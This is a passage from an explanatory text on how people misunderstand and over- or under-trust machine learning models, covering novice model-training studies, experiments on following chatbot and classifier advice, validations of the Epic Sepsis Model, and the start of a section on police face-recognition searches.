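Hong and colleagues say that "many" participants assumed the model would read text, but they give no count. Their evidence comes from written comments. One participant wrote of the model recognising cereals "by name", and another wanted a shot "where the writing and the size are clear". Eighteen people mentioned logos or labels as important for training, which is probably the upper limit on how many made this assumption.

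Most of those 18 people may not have believed anything false. The label usually distinguishes one spice jar from another, and a network can use its colours and shapes without reading a word. It was therefore sensible to photograph the label or logo, as 98 of 100 people did. Even the comment about clear writing could have come from someone who thought of the writing as a pattern. The remark about recognising cereals by name is better evidence of a false belief, but it is only one remark, and people also talk loosely about a machine that displays a name on the screen.

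The photos are even weaker evidence. Eight people opened or reshaped an object, for instance by taking off a lid, and four photographed the contents, such as cinnamon powder. One of these four explained that it was important to show the "different ways the spice could be portrayed". That is a fairly good reason to vary the photos if the phone is supposed to recognise the spice anywhere. The last layer can learn to give a jar and a heap of powder the same name from examples of both, without any information that the powder comes out of the jar. Someone who thought the machine could work out what was in the jar would not have needed to photograph the powder. But nobody tested their model on the contents, so these people may not have expected to use it that way.

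The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a few people expected the app to read text, but almost none that people expected it to infer what a jar contains. An interviewer could have settled this by asking what the model would do with a jar labelled in plain black type, or with a powder it had never been shown.

People were wrong to expect this app to read, because its last layer had learned three visual categories and nothing about what words mean. Many phones today have models that read the text in photographs, so a person who expects a phone to recognise a cereal by the name on its box is now often right. The advice to vary the photos still applies whenever somebody fits a model to a small set of their own pictures.

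### Children who swapped their models

If people test their own models too gently, someone else might test them better. Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, tried this with 14 children aged seven to 13. The children used Teachable Machine, a Google web page where users train a model to recognise three categories from webcam images. They trained their models on folded paper shapes, then swapped with a partner and tested each other's.

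Teachable Machine also relies on a network already trained on other pictures. It turns each training picture into a list of features, then gives a new picture the category whose examples have the most similar lists. Near-identical training pictures again add little, because their lists are nearly the same. The page shows a percentage for each category, called a confidence score, which changes with the camera's view.

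Three of the children kept training until this score reached 100%. They treated it roughly as Yang's adults treated percentage accuracy, though it describes only how strongly the model favours one answer for a single picture. An 11-year-old called Sandy in the paper saw the score stay at 100% for the wrong category and concluded that the model was confused.

Trying each other's models exposed faults that the children had missed in their own tests. Several had trained with their faces in the picture, and their models stopped working when someone else sat in front of the camera. One model reacted to a girl in a tie-dye shirt who had been in the background during training. Another classified the blue coat of the boy who had trained it as a blue paper shape. Zech's pneumonia model had the same kind of fault, but the children could find the misleading clue by moving out of the picture.

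People who noticed a fault did not always fix it correctly. John, aged eight, saw that his model became unreliable when his partner used it. He trained a new one with coloured stickers held right over the camera to keep faces and the background out of view. The new model was reliable, but it could only identify colours. Kevin, who had worn the blue coat, fixed that problem but misdiagnosed the remaining errors. The changing background caused them, but he blamed white light because it contains all the colours of the rainbow.

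Three children waved their shapes while recording, and one of them, Caleb, said that the model "did better with motion". The model processed one still picture at a time and could not detect motion, but waving may still have helped by producing pictures from many angles. All three children found no problems in their own tests, but ran into some when they demonstrated their models to the group.

Dwivedi and colleagues present the belief about motion, like the adults' beliefs, as a misconception about the model's ability to reason. But detecting motion, reading a word and knowing that cinnamon comes in jars are very different abilities, and a person can be wrong about whether a model has one of them without believing that machines in general think.

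The children dealt with errors differently from Yang's adults. All of them threw away a set of training pictures and started again at least once, and only four ever added to a set. This may have more to do with the tool than with their age, since recording a new set with a webcam takes very little time, while a company's data may have taken years to collect.

It is hard to judge how much the children learned from swapping, because there was no comparison group that did not swap. The 12 adults in the room asked leading questions and sometimes supplied the answer, as when one told a boy that the girl in the tie-dye shirt had been in his training pictures. The children also belonged to a university design team and had experience evaluating new technology.

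Zimmermann-Niefield and colleagues found narrow testing in a study of only five young athletes, who trained models to recognise their own movements from sensor data. Hong and colleagues quote the researchers' description of the models as having apparently "high reliability but questionable validity". An athlete who repeats a movement exactly as she trained it will get the right answer every time, which makes the model look reliable. But this test doesn't show whether the model would recognise the movement during a match, which is a question of validity. John's stickers are an extreme case of the same problem, because he raised the score by making the examples less like what he had set out to recognise.

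People do learn correct ideas from training a model. In *TofuML* (2025), a study of a device that lets novices train a model on sounds, one participant noticed that gaps in a recording lowered accuracy and concluded that a model needs clean data. Another was surprised that the model worked after only four recordings. Four were enough for the sounds this person tried, but the experience could mislead them about harder tasks.

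Experience may also teach people to expect errors. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* (Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues, 2024), ten children aged eight to 13 who had already trained such models invented their own machines on paper. Most expected their machines to make mistakes and planned to correct them by adding examples or retraining, while some imagined a machine that would repair itself. Nobody had asked the children whether they expected mistakes before they first trained a model, so they may have done so all along.

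### How three findings became one claim

In their review of earlier research, Dwivedi and colleagues (2021) list three common misconceptions among adults: that accuracy is the only measure of performance, that consistency means teaching with the same example over and over, and that the machine can reason. They cite Yang and colleagues for the first and Hong and colleagues for the other two. They also write that such misconceptions and pitfalls "led to problematic deployments", but cite no source for this.

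The evidence behind the list is uneven. Yang's interviews reasonably support the point about accuracy. The point about consistency comes from five written comments among 100 people, which show that the belief exists but not that it is common. The point about reasoning depends on a few ambiguous comments and on photos that have a simpler explanation.

Only Yang's study covers deployment, and the cases it reports concern accuracy. Nobody used the crowdworkers' models after the experiment. Someone who thinks it helps to repeat the same picture could well end up with an app that fails in another room, but neither study followed anyone to whom this happened. Nor did either find anyone who had deployed a model because they thought it could reason.

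## Experiments on when people follow a model's advice

Most people who use a model did not build it and never see its training data. They see its advice on one case at a time and must decide whether to follow it. Researchers study when people follow bad advice by asking them questions with known answers and controlling when the model is wrong.

### Similar animals and crowded squares

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) tested when 175 adults followed a model's advice. Participants first took a 22-question test on logic, mathematics and machine learning, then answered 32 questions about photographs. Half of the photograph questions asked which of two similar animals, such as a leopard or a jaguar, was in a picture, and the other half asked which of two pictures had more people in it. Participants saw only the pictures for a quarter of the questions. For the rest, they also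 saw a real image model's answer, sometimes with four short videos that were either optional or required. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, how often it was right on that kind of question, and the figures behind the answer on the screen.

Suresh and colleagues picked the questions so that the model was wrong on half of them. Without advice, people identified 59% of the animals correctly and chose the larger crowd 72% of the time. When the advice was right, both figures rose to about 90%. When it was wrong, they fell to 22% for animals and 35% for crowds. The crowd results are more worrying, because most people could answer those questions alone, but most got them wrong after seeing wrong advice.

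People showed some judgment about when to follow the model, rejecting 29% of its wrong answers but only about 10% of its right ones. They rejected wrong answers more often when something looked odd, such as a dark photograph or very low, nearly equal probabilities for both animals. Still, they followed 72% of the wrong advice about animals and 59% of the wrong advice about crowds.

Nineteen participants scored above 60% on the machine learning questions, and they had also done well in mathematics and logic. They too agreed with the model more often when they could see its answer. But wrong advice misled them less than it misled people with little knowledge, and their accuracy fell clearly below its unaided level only when they had to watch the videos. With 19 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop on the other questions. Knowing about machine learning did not fully protect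 people from being misled, as Suresh and colleagues stress, but it probably helped. People's ratings of their own knowledge were unreliable, since more people in the lowest-scoring group had called themselves experts than in either of the higher groups.

According to Suresh and colleagues, all four kinds of information raised trust, but the evidence is uneven. On the crowd questions, people agreed with the model eight percentage points more often when they had to watch all the videos than when they saw only its answer. On the animal questions, the increase was under four points, which may be due to chance. For each of the four videos, people who had watched it were more likely to follow wrong advice that looked normal. But some of them had chosen to watch and may have been more inclined to trust the model anyway. The evidence is clearer that the videos did not, on the whole, help people reject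 wrong advice. Even the video that could reveal that the model was nearly undecided helped only people who were good at mathematics, if it helped at all.

Following the model was more reasonable than these results suggest. In the researchers' own tests, the models had been right on at least 72% of questions of each kind, and participants could not know that half of the answers they saw would be wrong. If *p* is the share of questions on which a model is right, then:

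accuracy with advice = *p* × accuracy after right advice + (1 − *p*) × accuracy after wrong advice

For the animals, this equals the unaided 59% when *p* is about 53%. For the crowds, it equals the unaided figure when *p* is about 66%. So on a typical set of pictures, the same people would probably have done better with the models than without them, if they had followed the advice as often as they did in the experiment.

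### The accuracy people hear about

People often know only a model's accuracy. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested how that figure affects whether people follow the model. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented. Without help, people were right 51% of the time, about the same as chance. A simple model was right 87% of the time. People who saw its predictions were right 62% of the time, or 75% if the screen also stated the model's accuracy. They would have been right about 87% of the time if they had always followed the model, so they followed it too little.

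Lai and Tan then told other groups that the same model was right 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. People followed it only slightly less as the figure fell. Even those told "50%" followed it more than people who had seen no figure, although being right half the time is no better than guessing when there are only two possible answers. Adding that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times" lowered the share of verdicts people followed by about 10%, to roughly the same level as among people who had seen no figure.

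Lai and Tan suggest that people struggle to interpret percentages. The frequency wording helped, but it did not make people ignore the model. Understanding a figure may also not be enough to use it well. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies made a system's accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve people's decisions about when to rely on it.

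People usually also see how a model performs. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy. In their first experiment, 1,994 people read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some people read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others saw no accuracy figure.

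These accuracy figures were all true. The researchers had built four models that achieved them on 500 other cases, and used 40 dates for which all four models made the same predictions. A model with 60% accuracy can therefore perform identically to one with 95% accuracy over 40 cases.

People changed their answers to match the model more often, and reported trusting it more, when its stated accuracy was higher. Halfway through, they saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy mattered less. In a second experiment, it still mattered to people who saw the model score 100%, but it had almost no effect on those who saw it score 55%. Sensibly, people seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust the model more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer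 and Yin, 2022) later found that both stated and observed accuracy generally influenced people more than the confidence a model displayed in its predictions.

### Errors that people notice

Outside experiments, people rarely see a model's score, so they have to judge the model by the errors they notice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022) showed people 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labeled as describing either a laptop or a jacket. Ten sentences were easy, such as one about pockets and a hood. Ten were difficult, and ten could have described either product, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

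The researchers wrote labels to imitate three classifiers, each with eight errors and an accuracy of 73%. The first made all its errors on easy sentences, the second on difficult sentences and the third on impossible sentences, which nobody could classify. On average, the 45 people who saw each set of labels estimated the accuracy at 66% for the first, 73% for the second and 78% for the third. The third classifier got eight of the ten impossible sentences wrong, but people agreed with 67% of its labels for them. Some participants said they agreed with the label when in doubt.

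Participants did not know whether a machine had produced the labels, so the result is not specific to models. But it matters for models because people often consult a model about things they don't know, which is when they are least likely to notice an error. A lawyer who tests a chatbot on her own specialism will catch mistakes that she would miss in another field of law.

How people react to explanations may also depend on whether they can judge a case themselves. In Lai and Tan's experiment, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews made people follow the model more. But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), random highlights lowered people's trust in a model that flagged offensive tweets with 76% accuracy. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so they could probably see that the highlighted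 words were irrelevant. Lai and Tan's participants could not check the highlights this way because they could not tell an invented review from a real one.

### Chatbots that give wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people think about a chatbot's answers before adopting them, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

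In the first of three experiments, 359 people each solved seven puzzles, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer about half the puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Those with access opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of the chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

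The 80% figure covers only cases where people consulted the chatbot. They often left the chat closed, so they consulted it and adopted its wrong answer on only about 42% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. Some would have given the same wrong answer without help because it was the tempting one, so the change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access to one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. By the formula above, access to such a chatbot improves average accuracy if it is right on more than about 36% of puzzles. This one was above that threshold, so people with access did slightly better on average.

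The experiment also records only people's answers, so it can't show how they reached them. Someone who adopts a wrong answer may have read the explanation carefully and mistakenly found it convincing, rather than accepting the answer without thinking.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% among people who had neither pay nor feedback. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback, but two other papers from 2026 help to do so.

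Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the effect of money without feedback. They asked people about small visual details in six films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and used a chatbot that almost always got these details wrong. In one of their five experiments, people without access to the chatbot declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people with access declined only 3%. The drop was just as large when the chatbot's answer appeared automatically.

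In another of these experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for saying that they didn't know. The incentives made people with the chatbot consult it slightly less and raised their accuracy from 10% to 17%. People with the same incentives but no chatbot were right 33% of the time. On these averages, someone with the chatbot lost about 38 cents over the six questions and someone without it about 8 cents, while someone who said "I don't know" to all six would have lost nothing.

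Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to chatbots like these had some reason to expect a correct answer. The participants trusted this chatbot too much, but the experiment does not show that their general opinion of chatbots was too high.

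Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the effect of feedback. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for a particular answer. It was right about all, half or none of the first four of these five questions. The researchers warned participants that it might be wrong.

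Across four experiments, people who received feedback after each conversation adopted a previously helpful chatbot's answers 67% of the time and an unhelpful one's answers 21% of the time. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues treat as no real difference. People evidently could not tell from the conversations alone that a chatbot was always wrong.

Even with feedback, people relied more on the chatbot when they were unsure of their own answer. The first four questions in the first experiment were ones they had answered confidently. When the unhelpful chatbot disagreed with them, 56% adopted its answer on the first question but only 35% did on the fourth. They had been unsure about the fifth question, and 61% adopted the chatbot's answer, although they had just seen it fail four times in a row. In a questionnaire afterwards, they also rated it as wrong most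 of the time. So they overrelied on the chatbot without overtrusting it much, because they knew its advice was bad but had little other basis for an answer. Since there were only two possible answers, they could have used its record by choosing the opposite of its recommendation.

In all three papers, access to a chatbot raised people's confidence by more than their accuracy.

| Experiment | Correct answers | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
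|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, without a chatbot | 46% | 65 |
| Shaw and Nave, with a chatbot that was right about half the time | about 51% | 77 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, without a chatbot | 28% | 30 |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, with a chatbot that was almost always wrong | 10% | 76 |
| Jones and colleagues, fifth question before the conversation | 51% | 21 |
| Jones and colleagues, fifth question after the conversation | 47% | 76 |

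The jump in Jones and colleagues' experiment is partly due to its design, because they chose the fifth question from those each person had been least sure about. Shaw and Nave found that confidence did not clearly fall as the chatbot gave more wrong answers.

### When people abandon a model and when they prefer it

People can also trust a model too little. As Yin and colleagues recount, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it predicts better than humans. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people predicting such things as the popularity of songs trusted advice more if they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a human expert. This opposite effect is known as algorithm appreciation.

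Both findings can be true because they concern different situations. People become averse to an algorithm after seeing it fail, but they can prefer its advice before they know its record. The results of Jones and colleagues fit this, since reliance on the chatbot started high and fell only when people received evidence of errors. People's preferences also depend on the alternative and the subject. Logg's participants preferred the algorithm less strongly when they had to choose between its prediction and their own, and Yeomans and colleagues found that people preferred human recommendations for jokes even when a computer's were better.

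Learning about a model's errors does not always make people averse to using it. Yin's participants learned that the model had been wrong on a fifth of the dates, and many trusted it more because they had done worse themselves. They saw the model's total beside their own, not its individual mistakes, which may have made the mistakes easier to accept. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were also more willing to use an algorithm's predictions if they could adjust them slightly.

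Abandoning a model after an error is a mistake only if the person then does worse without it. Someone who stops using a model that is right 55% of the time may have learned that it is often wrong.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people adopted a chatbot's answer 83% of the time and another participant's answer 65% of the time. This looks like algorithm appreciation, though the chatbot may also have argued better. Logg's comparison is better evidence of a preference for algorithms themselves, because it compared advice by where people believed it came from.

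### What carries over to newer models

The older experiments used models much weaker than today's, and in nearly all of these studies the researchers decided how often the advice would be wrong. Their figures therefore don't show how often a current chatbot gives its users wrong answers. If it does so less often than the advice in the studies, following it will lead to a right answer more often.

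The effect of a wrong answer on someone who cannot check it seems to occur with both older and newer models. Suresh and colleagues found it with image classifiers in 2020, and the three papers from 2026 found it with chatbots. Feedback also helped in both Yin's speed-dating experiment and the conversations with GPT-4.5. The older results may underestimate the influence of chatbots, because a chatbot can respond to objections, while an image classifier gives only a label and perhaps a number. Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people substantially more often than a bare statement of which answer was correct.

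Researchers know much less about how people treat a chatbot that is nearly always right. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is usually correct. The helpful chatbot in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues comes closest to such a model. It gave four right answers in a row, and feedback confirmed each one. It then argued for a wrong answer to the fifth question with 24 of the participants, and 23 of them adopted that answer.

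## A hospital sepsis alarm bought on its reported performance

The people in these experiments learned whether the advice was right only if the researchers told them. A hospital that installs a warning system is in much the same position until somebody compares its alarms with what happened to the patients. Researchers have done this several times for the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score included in the medical record software of the American company Epic Systems.

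Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

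### From a score to an alarm

Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100, based on vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, a doctor who studied the model there, describes the score as the percent chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The first version was a logistic regression, a simple kind of model that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Epic developed it with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

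Each hospital sets the threshold score that triggers an alarm. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and that a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6. A 6% chance of sepsis within six hours would be a serious risk, even though the scale goes up to 100, since only about 7% of hospital stays at Michigan involved sepsis at any point.

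Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for how well the scores ranked patients.

### What happened in 1,000 hospital stays

In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at the threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and precision 12%. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the counts are as follows (rounding leaves some totals off by one).

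| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 774 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the alarm would have missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Nobody could work out these numbers from the AUC alone.

The table counts each stay once, however often the alarm went off. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient with lung disease who was short of breath and had a rapid heartbeat. Warnings about him appeared two or three times a day, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

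Most of the 22 patients whom the model correctly flagged received antibiotics in time. The Michigan team counted a case as missed by doctors if the patient had received no antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. The model flagged 183 such patients, or about five per 1,000 stays. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* correctly reports that these were 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. MedCity News wrote instead that the model had found 7% of the patients whom doctors missed. The true rate is probably much higher, because doctors had not missed all 2,552.

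MedCity News also mistook the AUC for accuracy. Its article criticizing the model reported that it classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. That figure was the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients. The model's accuracy, the measure of quality most people know, was about 80% at Michigan's threshold.

### Alarms that follow the doctor

A sepsis model can do well in tests by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor is worried about a feverish patient and orders antibiotics at two o'clock. Antibiotic orders are one of the model's inputs, so at a quarter past two the patient's risk score rises above the alarm threshold. At three o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary test counts this as a correct prediction made 45 minutes in advance, although the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing new from the alarm.

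Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters by calculating the model's performance on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures, or a lactate test as signs that doctors suspected sepsis. Lactate is a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
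|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Before the first order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

Some of this drop occurred because less is known about a patient early in a hospital stay, so any model will do worse. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the decline might therefore have occurred even if Epic's model had not used any information about doctors' behaviour. The method of scoring may have contributed too. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's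 highest score in the included period. Patients without sepsis could have days of scores, while those who developed it often had only a few hours' worth, so patients without sepsis had more chances of a high score.

The alarms also came late in Texas. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half the alarms came no earlier than the sepsis they were supposed to predict. Within a six-hour window, the model caught about 15% of cases, and fewer than 8% of its alarms were right.

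### Epic's reply

Epic answered that the Michigan team had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. The threshold was 6, which was within Epic's recommended range and was the one the hospital used in practice. A higher threshold would suit ordinary doctors and nurses better because it reduces false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than the 33% of cases that the model caught at 6, and no change of threshold could have raised the AUC.

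Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients when they "otherwise might have been missed", as Jercich reports. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. If a check takes five minutes and staff do one per patient, that is a little over three hours of work to get one person treated sooner. Since each hour of delay is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, many hospitals would consider that worthwhile. But the estimate depends on staff continuing to check after dozens of false alarms, and it excludes repeated alarms about the same patient.

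Epic's own figure may also have been correct. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what counted as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Hospitals would often not have billed for sepsis that nobody noticed, so the model would have learned to treat those patients as healthy. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of American health authorities. In another hospital study, Cull and colleagues identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

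Performance also varied between hospitals and over time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three studies totaling 922,754 cases and reports an average AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. When Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, the share of patients who set off an alarm on a given day rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. Some of these patients may well have had sepsis, since Covid-19 can cause it, but staff had more than twice as many alarms per patient to handle.

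### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It is a more complex model, and Epic advises hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The company also adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Andrew Wong was also the first author of the 2021 study. The new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site. Its AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers excluded scores produced after doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

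Most of the new version's alarms were still false. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alarms were right, roughly twice the old version's share. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, and 20% of its alarms were right. Oregon Health & Science University, where sepsis was more than three times as common among patients, had an AUC of 0.85, but 26% of its alarms were right, the highest share of any site.

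The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alarms than it expected, or miss many more patients. The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. With them included, the model would have caught about 42% of cases there, although a warning within the first hour might not have helped these patients much.

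Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States. For nearly six months, the model scored patients without showing doctors the results, so the alarms could not influence treatment. The researchers compared the scores with three common definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 and precision was 11%. Under the one used for US hospital quality reports, the AUC was 0.94, but precision was only about 7% because fewer patients met that definition and more of the alarms counted as false.

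Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis. Their results mostly support this, but under the training definition the AUC dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The new version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one, though it is too early to say the problem is gone.

It is also unclear whether either version saves lives. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alarms based on the first version began. Dutta and colleagues warn that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes, and that greater attention to sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Burgin and colleagues found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the model.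 However, none of the validation studies traced a patient's death or injury to the alarm.

### What the hospitals could have known

There is little direct evidence that hospitals adopted the model because they misunderstood its AUC. The validation studies tested the model's predictions and did not survey the people who chose it about what they had expected. Those people also had other reasons to choose it, and could have done so despite doubts about the model. Epic did not charge extra for it, and it ran inside a record system that the hospitals already had. An investigation by the news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and required hospitals to have a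 sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's.

CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* describes a performance report from Epic in which 16% of alarms were right at a threshold of 4%, and 50% at a threshold of 40%. The reported negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alarm who do not have sepsis, was 93% at the lower threshold and 97% at the higher. An interviewee took this as a sign that the model was designed so that "we are not missing anybody". But when sepsis is rare, almost any model has a high negative predictive value. At Michigan it was 95% even though the model missed two thirds of the cases, and a model that never raised an alarm would have reached 93%. The interviewee did say that specificity needed to improve.

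Anyone who received the same report had some warning about false alarms, because it showed that about five out of six alarms would be wrong at a threshold of 4%. At Michigan, about seven out of eight were wrong, which is only somewhat worse. Someone who had seen only the AUC and expected most alarms to be right would have been mistaken even if the model had matched its advertised AUC. The second version had an AUC of 0.82 at Michigan, within the range that Epic had advertised for the first, and 87% of its alarms there were false.

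The drop in AUC to 0.63 at Michigan was much harder to foresee. Epic said that administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs, but a formula does not show how well a model will rank a particular hospital's patients. To find that out, a hospital has to run the model silently, decide which patients really had sepsis and compare those findings with the model's output. A hospital smaller than Mass General Brigham can do this. With 2,000 stays a year and sepsis in 7% of them, it would have about 140 cases, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about eight percentage points and to tell a sensitivity of 33% from one of 60%. Finding staff who can extract the data and choose a suitable definition of sepsis is harder. In an editorial about the 2021 study, researchers from San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to pay for such people, much as they pay clinicians to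 adapt national guidelines to local patients.

Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of American hospitals, write that health systems often introduce sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients. Some hospitals that refined Epic's model reported benefits, but the work took them at least a year.

The doctors and nurses who received the alarms seem to have trusted the model less over time. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alarms that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched them off. Unlike most participants in the chatbot experiments, the doctors and nurses could discover a false alarm by examining the patient. They had no such feedback about the cases the model missed, because a patient without an alarm looks the same on the screen whether or not sepsis is developing.

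In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 used the second. Some of those still using the first may think it works well enough, while others may know its record but lack the staff to train and test the new one.

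## Police who treated a face match as an identification

To check a match from a face search, a detective needs evidence other than the face, because the software picked that person for looking like the suspect. In several American cases, police instead asked somebody else whether the two faces looked alike, and then arrested a person who had nothing to do with the crime.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

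A face search starts with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. A model turns the face into a list of numbers. Developers train such models to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The software scores how similar the probe image's list is to the list for each photo in a database, such as driving licence photos or mugshots, and displays the highest-scoring photos in order.

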